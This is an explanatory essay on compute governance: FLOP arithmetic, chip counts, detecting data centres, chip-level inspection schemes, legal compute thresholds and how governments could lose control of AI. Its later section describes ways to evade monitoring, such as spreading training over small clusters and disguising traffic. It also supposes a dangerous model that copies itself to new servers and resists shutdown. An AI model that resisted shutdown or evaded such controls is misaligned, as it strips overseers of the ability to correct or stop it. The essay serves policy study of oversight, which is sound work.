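# Does the need for huge training runs make dangerous AI visible and controllable?

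## What a large training run is, in compute and data

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and computation ("compute") it needs. Companies build today's strongest AI systems through training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust a program to trillions of words of text. Anyone can copy data and software at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them take up buildings and draw power. Some researchers conclude that any AI competent enough to be dangerous must come from a training run that governments can see and control.

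Other researchers think this is already false or soon will be. Much of the disagreement is about how much computation a dangerous system requires, how much someone could do unnoticed, and how fast the requirement falls.

### From text to a trained model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next token. Training is the search for parameters that make these predictions good. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as an iterative process in which the parameters adapt as the model processes a large amount of data.

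Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a convenient example because Meta published most of the relevant figures. According to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. A Llama token covers about four characters of English. Roughly half of the text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code, and the rest was text in languages other than English.

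That text belongs to the first stage, pretraining, in which the model only predicts the next token. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Pretraining produces a raw model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions, so developers add post-training. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards the better attempts, and the parameters change to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that reinforcement learning is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants.

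When training ends, the parameters stop changing. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes far less hardware than training it. Stored at two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1-405B fills 810 gigabytes, which fits on two ordinary servers with eight chips each. Meta used up to 16,384 chips to train it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a similar contrast for frontier models in general, with 10,000 or 100,000 chips needed to train one and a single cluster of a few chips to run it. Inference still uses most of the world's AI compute because so many people run models at once.

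### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

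For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass uses the error to calculate how each parameter should change, and takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

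Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 6 × (405 × 10^9 parameters) × (15.6 × 10^12 tokens), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported figure. The finished model needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so the compute used to train it would be enough to produce about 47 trillion tokens.

In a common design called "mixture-of-experts", each token passes through only a fraction of the model's parameters, and the rule should count only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training text, applies the rule to a list of openly available models. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active for any token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1-405B has nearly the same total number of parameters and was trained on slightly less text, but its training took about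 29 times as much compute.

A developer with a fixed budget of FLOP has to choose between a bigger model and more text. To find the best balance, Meta trained small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget, and extrapolated. For 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta built. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that, as budgets grow, loss depends less on the exact model size near the optimum, so a developer can trade some parameters for tokens, or the reverse, with little loss of quality.

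The rule leaves out post-training, which a count of training compute now has to include. The omission mattered little in 2024, when post-training usually meant fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers have since scaled post-training up. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a new state-of-the-art model, yet it took less training compute in total than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, attributes this to the increase in post-training.

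The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI (2026) also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold altogether. But in December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the thread, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

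### Chips, days and megawatts

A compute figure such as 10^26 FLOP can be converted into an amount of hardware. Nvidia's H100 has been a standard AI chip since 2023, and analysts often count other chips in H100-equivalents. During most of Llama's pretraining, each H100 delivered about 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful FLOP per second, or 41% of its rated speed. Chips lose much of the rest waiting for data from other chips.

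At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a single H100 would need close to 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 H100s would need 29 days. The same calculation gives 67 days for Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained on 16,384 chips. Real runs take longer because hardware breaks. Faulty chips alone interrupted the Llama run 148 times in the period for which Meta published a log.

A training run's power demand can be estimated from its chip count. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the other components in its server also use power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server and calculates that 20,000 H100s consume more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. At that rate, 100,000 chips consume about 127 megawatts, comparable to a hundred thousand American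 homes. The figure for a whole data centre is somewhat higher. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 160 megawatts for every 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power.

Someone with a tenth of the chips can do the same training run in ten times the time, drawing a tenth of the power. But if a run takes too long, a rival who starts later can finish first, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it. The table uses nine months as the slow case and 30 days as the fast one, and assumes that every chip computes at the rate achieved in Llama's training run. The power figures cover only the servers.

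| Training compute (FLOP) | Model near this size | H100s for 30 days | Power | H100s for nine months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Trinity Large | 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 110 | 0.14 MW |
| 10^25 | | 9,600 | 12 MW | 1,100 | 1.4 MW |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 37,000 | 47 MW | 4,100 | 5 MW |
| 10^26 | | 96,000 | 123 MW | 11,000 | 14 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 480,000 | 615 MW | 54,000 | 68 MW |

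Spreading a 10^26 training run over more time reduces the number of H100s it needs from 96,000 to about 11,000. Newer chips reduce the number further, because each does the work of several H100s.

### Less data is not the same as less compute

People often say that AI learns "inefficiently", which can refer to either its sample efficiency or its compute efficiency. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and compute efficiency is how little training compute it needs.

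Suppose two models get the same score on an exam. Model A has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Model B has a trillion parameters and was trained on half a trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. B is four times as sample-efficient as A but less compute-efficient. It used 2.5 times as much compute because each token passed through ten times as many parameters.

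Repeating data also increases compute without adding any new text. Training a model on the same half-trillion tokens ten times takes ten times the compute of a single pass, because the rule counts a token each time the model processes it.

Training runs that use nearly the same compute can use very different amounts of data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two such runs by DeepMind. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on 325 billion tokens and took 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, about four times as many, and took 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% more.

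Humans learn from far less text than any of these models, so they are far more sample-efficient. A machine that was equally sample-efficient would not necessarily need less compute, and much of the dispute depends on whether it would.

### The argument in three premises

"Dangerous" needs a definition first. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. On that definition an AI that is harmless in itself but very good at AI research counts as dangerous. The argument then runs:

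1. An AI competent enough to be dangerous can only come from a very large training run.
2. Governments can observe training runs of that size.
3. Governments can control what they observe.

Therefore governments can prevent dangerous AI from coming into existence, if they decide to.

The first two premises work together only if "very large" means larger than anything an actor could manage unseen. The safety margin is the compute needed to train a dangerous model divided by the compute an actor could use unobserved. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP and that someone could hide 1,000 H100s for nine months. The hidden chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the margin would be about 11. At a margin of one or less, the actor would have enough hidden compute to train the model.

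Sastry and colleagues supply much of the case for the argument, but they conclude only that governing compute can play an important role among other tools. Their claim that compute is detectable supports premise 2, and their claim that it is excludable (whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them) supports premise 3.

Critics of premise 1 make two different objections. Some compare machines with the brain and argue that the need for enormous runs comes from present methods, so a learner that worked as the brain does could become dangerous with little compute. Others doubt that training compute measures danger under any method. Heim and Koessler cite a 2024 paper in which Hooker questions compute as a proxy for risk and warns that compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply, may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede that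 the proxy is imperfect and that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, but they defend thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

Barnett's objection is harder to classify because it is about time. Barnett thinks governments still have the option of restraint but could lose it. Better algorithms, or an entirely new way of building AI, would undermine premise 1 by letting small runs produce dangerous models. Premise 2 would fail if developers learned to spread one run over many small clusters, or if enough chips ended up where no government tracks them.

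Someone can also accept both of those premises but reject premise 3. A government may know where a rival state is training a model but have no way to stop it. Control also has to come in time, because a finished model is a file, about a terabyte for the largest open ones by Barnett's figure. A government that acts after the run has ended must find every copy or police the far smaller clusters that can run the model.

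## The case that large training runs can be seen and controlled

To train a model, a developer needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that large training runs can be seen and controlled because compute, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be copied. A chip that is busy with one company's work cannot do another's, and moving it across a border means physically shipping it.

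They also need a reason to think that dangerous systems will take a lot of compute, and they point to developers' spending. Over the 13 years to 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350 million-fold, while the compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying far more chips, because performance kept improving in a regular way as compute rose. New capabilities also tend to appear first in the largest models. A government that watches the largest runs is therefore watching the most likely source of new dangers, even if it misses others.

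Most product regulation applies when somebody sells or uses the product. Sastry and colleagues expect most AI regulation to work the same way, but think it would come too late for the worst risks. Finished models are easy to copy and run, so criminals or foreign states could steal one and use it in secret. Some harms can spread well beyond the computer running the model, for example if a model designs a pathogen and the design gets out. A very capable model could even do damage inside the company that built it, before release.

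So they look upstream, at what goes into a model. They rate each input, and the trained model itself, on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

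The ratings are the authors' judgements, but the reasons behind the first column are mostly physical.

### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Tens of thousands of chips in one place need a large power connection, and a cooling plant to match, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. According to Sastry and colleagues, the buildings can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars, and getting permits and power for them is complicated. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts (MW) existed in 2023. They acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

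Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, because they control the cables through which users send it instructions. Even a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the owner notices. Governments can't cut off access to a published algorithm in this way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Chips are easy to quantify because an inspector can count them, and each model has a known speed, memory size and rate of communication with other chips. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time available gives the most training compute their owner could have used. No similar calculation works for talent, since a scientist's citation count, for instance, depends heavily on age and field.

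The supply chain for advanced AI chips relies on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, relies on those machines to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for chips in the most advanced classes, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip. Other types of AI chip bring in more designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute.

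Because so few factories make these chips, Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that would record each chip when it is new and each time it is resold. They think it would be very hard to build a secret factory that could make unregistered "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art.

### How outsiders notice a large run

Epoch AI looks for data centres using mostly public sources, so its work gives a fair idea of what anyone can see. Its researchers start with news stories, company announcements and social media posts. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and large new buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

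The cooling equipment is also a good guide to the site's size, because a site cannot use more power than it can remove as heat. The researchers count and measure the fans, then enter the results into a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, they found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit document, converts to about 212 MW. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The researchers then work out the number of chips from the power and what they know about which chips the owner has been buying.

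Air quality permits also help. Owners normally need one for diesel generators, which pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Thermal images from drones can help show when a site has started operating. Company accounts provide separate evidence of chip sales, since Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware and has disclosed shipments of its main product lines. Epoch AI uses such figures to estimate the number of chips sold, mostly to within a factor of about 1.5.

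None of this reveals whether a site is training a model or answering customers' questions, but the cloud company running it has a better idea. Most AI developers rent their chips, and cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much compute each customer has used. The network traffic also differs, because answering questions involves a constant exchange with users over the internet, while training mostly reads data stored on the site. Sastry and colleagues suggest "know your customer" rules that would require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report very large jobs to a regulator. They warn that a regulator holding such records would be an unusually attractive target for spies.

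As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is a lot for a nonprofit with no legal powers. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a similar model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies. A government could add classified satellites and the power to demand documents.

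Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites, particularly among the many data centres below 100 MW. Even a training run the size of Grok 4's would stay below 100 MW if it were spread over nine months. Satellite images are therefore weak evidence for slow runs, and detecting them depends more on chip sales, cloud records and inspections. A developer can also spread training over many sites, which loses some efficiency and makes each site less conspicuous but does not reduce the total number of chips that someone has to buy or rent.

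### Who holds the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20%. The dataset includes only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative. It also records where the machines are, but customers can use them from other countries.

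In March 2025, the largest known system was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 MW. By late November 2026, the largest on Epoch AI's list was Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, more than seven times that of Colossus. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The 99 data centres on the list have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly double New York City's peak demand.

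China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is still roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough on paper for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, so American dominance of total capacity doesn't limit runs of that size to American companies.

Ownership is a better guide than location to who could be made to cooperate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The best-known AI developers are often their tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. It gives these estimates for December 2025:

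| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five leading developers' totals add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating worldwide at that point, so a regulator who watched only those developers would miss more than half of the world's AI compute. Watching the five big owners of compute would cover much more.

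Watching only the largest owners would still leave out 29% of the world's AI compute. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so that share is nearly six million, around 500 times the 11,000 that a nine-month run of 10^26 FLOP requires. A government could fairly easily identify the companies that own many of those chips. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its estimates for China. Concentration makes it manageable to watch most of the world's compute, but a dangerous run might need only a fraction of a percent of it.

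### Checking afterwards what the chips did

Even a complete list of chips would not show what their owners had done with them, because a forbidden model and a permitted one can use the same hardware and differ only in code and data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to find out afterwards how the chips were used. It is meant for governments checking their own companies and for states checking each other under a treaty.

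The proposal relies on the chips holding the model's parameters in memory during training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece. Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, on average once every ten days, and save a copy of its piece. The owner would keep the copy. The chip, or a server that the inspectors trust, would keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Nobody can work back from the hash to the parameters, but if the owner later handed over an altered copy, its hash would not match.

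The developer would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run that produced that exact piece of the model. Each piece consists of millions or billions of numbers, so Shavit thinks it is plausibly very hard to invent a false history that ends in the same numbers. From a genuine transcript, inspectors could determine how much compute the run took, what kind of data it used and how the model scores on tests of dangerous skills. Shavit wants them to be able to do this without the developer having to reveal the data or the model itself.

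Inspectors would still need to examine some chips by hand. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but this usually damages the chip in ways an inspector would notice.

They would not need to examine many. Suppose that there are 10 million H100s in the world, all on a registry, and that someone uses some of them for a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. At the chips' full rated speed, finishing in 30 days takes about 49,000 of them, or 0.49% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a given chip saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A chip picked at random therefore exposes the run with a probability of about 0.47%. The chance that *n* random picks all miss it is

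(1 − 0.0047)^n

which falls to 10% when *n* is about 500. So inspectors who checked 500 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, would have a 90% chance of catching the run.

Snapshots from before the run passed the legal limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. The calculation therefore applies to the compute used beyond the limit, and Shavit's guarantee covers runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors could catch runs earlier by setting a lower threshold of their own.

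Slowing the run down would hardly help a developer evade inspection. The run would need fewer chips, but inspectors would have more months in which to pick one of them, and Shavit calculates that the chance of evasion would rise by less than 5%. This gives chip inspections a large advantage over satellite images, which are least useful for slow runs.

Smaller runs take much more work to catch, because halving the size of a run doubles the number of inspections needed. For a run the size of GPT-3's, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have to check 2.4 million chips a year. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year, assuming a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in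 2021. Shavit's assumed stock equals 30 million H100s, which is the same order of magnitude as the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

Shavit says the design has several unsolved problems. One is how to test a transcript for forgery efficiently and reliably. Another is that the same chips are used for other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no straightforward way to tell from a chip which kind of job it is running, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

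Chips without the necessary security features are a more basic difficulty. Shavit points out that the more unmonitored chips there are, the larger a training run must be before inspectors can reliably detect it. These chips are the hidden compute in the safety margin. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips when Shavit wrote, and they have now sold millions. Every chip sold before such logging becomes standard adds to this hidden compute.

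### The legal thresholds

Existing laws rely on compute thresholds instead, and the developer counts its own FLOP.

| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the government, report on the security of the parameters, share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
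| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Registration due by 1 January 2027 |

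The American order's threshold for biology was a thousand times lower than its general one, presumably because a specialised model of genes or proteins could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster, whatever they used it for.

New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect in 2027. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York bills.

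In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting enough chips would cost about $70 million for a training run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for one of 10^25, the European threshold. Satellites would not detect a slow run at that threshold, so in practice the European Commission depends on developers to report their runs honestly, and on cloud companies' records if it doubts those reports.

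Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Models trained with more compute tend to have a lower pretraining loss, models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each of these correlations is imperfect. The compute threshold would serve as a first filter. Models above it would then be tested for what they can do, and the results would determine which precautions the developer has to take. Any precautions imposed because of training compute alone should be removable if they prove unnecessary.

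They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses to society. The number of users helps the regulator decide where to look first, though it doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

Compute is a practical basis for a regulatory threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. The threshold is also hard to evade, because with a given set of methods, using less compute produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

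The right compute threshold is uncertain. Heim and Koessler think it could be lowered as algorithms become more efficient, because the same amount of compute then produces a more capable model. They think it could also be raised if evidence shows that models just above it are harmless.

Their advice to count only pretraining compute is out of date. It made more sense before post-training grew, and the EU AI Act's explanatory text already includes post-training in the count. A filter also has to catch the right models, which is harder to assume now that most of Anthropic's 2026 models are known to have used less than 10^26 FLOP.

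The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find. But no rule in the table requires developers to get a regulator's approval before starting a training run, however large.

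## The case that governments could lose this control

Large training runs are easy to see only because of their size. Sastry and colleagues, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), accept that every year people can reach a given level of performance with less, cheaper and more scattered compute, which makes training "somewhat less governable".

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could keep the option of restraining AI if they acted soon, but would lose it if several current trends continued.

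### How a training limit stops working

Governments could ban training runs above some amount of compute. According to Barnett, such a ban works only as long as training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and any model that people can train below the limit is harmless.

The first condition fails if developers learn to split one training run across many clusters, each too small to attract attention. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for the traffic between them. Barnett warns that monitoring smaller clusters is more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

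Better algorithms threaten both conditions. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the limit allows, governments can lower the limit, but that only helps on clusters they are monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

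Those judgements allow a rough estimate of how long control would last. If a dangerous run needs 10,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, the run would need 1,000 chips after about two years and 100 after about four. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, it would reach 100 chips in two years. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

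The second condition can also fail after training. Many models become more capable when they reason for longer before answering, which takes more inference compute but no extra training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project that Barnett mentored, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much, to match the original's performance. The gap was smaller in the token counts for scoring 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens of inference, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. In every period studied, the gains from longer reasoning levelled off. Longer reasoning therefore makes a training limit less reliable, but it can't fully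 make up for very low training compute.

Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose control, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track | Owners defeating the monitoring on their chips |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer inference | Distributed training; failure of restrictions on research | |
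| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

In Barnett's judgement, five of the pathways are almost impossible to reverse. All five release a method or a model file, which anyone who has it can easily copy. A government can seize chips or change its position on a treaty, but it can't take back an algorithm that researchers already know.

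### Training takes thousands of chips, running takes a few

Barnett puts so much weight on controlling training because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, took up to 16,384 chips to train but runs on 16.

Governments need to watch only the places that could train a dangerous model until one exists, but then they need to watch every place that could run it. Companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough to make 1.25 million groups of 16.

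Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A large training run holds many copies on different chips and saves intermediate versions. Even tamper-proof logs might not prove deletion, since an attacker can sometimes extract a model's parameters by measuring a chip's physical behaviour, and the developer is better placed to do this than any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

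If the developer shares the model with a small group, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, though they would struggle to confirm that they had. If thousands of people download it, control may be impossible. The worst case is a dangerous model that can copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown. Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and doubts that even these measures would be enough.

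A model that is good at AI research could improve algorithms through inference alone, so one failure to control its training would make later training runs smaller and harder to find.

GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* gives a reason the gap could narrow. If the best performance depends on long reasoning, each copy of a model needs more compute to run, and the first human-level systems could be very expensive to use. A thief with 16 chips would then get little use out of a stolen model.

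That protection would be temporary because, as Epoch AI points out, the cost of reaching a given capability by inference falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a model a hundred times too expensive for someone to run would become affordable in two to three years. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks.

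### Who reaches a capability, and when

Cheaper training helps the leading developers as well as everyone behind them. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe made this point about data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), and Pilz, Heim and Brown extended it to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The latter measure efficiency per dollar, which includes gains from cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

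Their model is

performance = *f*(*h*(investment))

where *h* converts dollars into FLOP and *f* converts FLOP into performance. Both improve over time. The investment needed for a fixed level of performance therefore falls, which they call the access effect. The performance that a fixed investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a leading developer can afford 10^26 FLOP, a mid-sized company 10^25 and a small lab 10^24. Suppose also that algorithms become ten times as efficient every two years while chip prices stay the same, and that with today's algorithms, training a model with dangerous capability X takes 10^27 FLOP and training one with a more dangerous capability, Y, takes 10^28.

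| Year | FLOP needed for X | FLOP needed for Y | Leader can train | Company can train | Small lab can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^28 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | 10^26 | 10^27 | X | Neither | Neither |
| 4 | 10^25 | 10^26 | X and Y | X | Neither |
| 6 | 10^24 | 10^25 | X and Y | X and Y | X |

Because of the access effect, the company can train X in year 4 and the small lab can in year 6. Meanwhile, the performance effect takes the leader from X to Y on the same budget. A government that watches only the leader sees each danger when it first appears, but by year 6 it overlooks two other developers that can train X.

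The length of the leader's head start depends on the ratio between the budgets:

head start in years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

The leader has a hundred times the small lab's compute, and efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, so the leader's head start is four years. If the leader increased its spending, it would reach X sooner and its head start would grow. The small lab would still reach X in year 6, so the warning would be longer only because the danger arrived earlier.

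Leading developers keep many of their algorithms secret, which slows their followers down. But followers don't have to train a model if somebody publishes one. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The head start on a capability that appears in a downloadable model is therefore closer to four months than four years.

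### Whether the head start is enough to prepare

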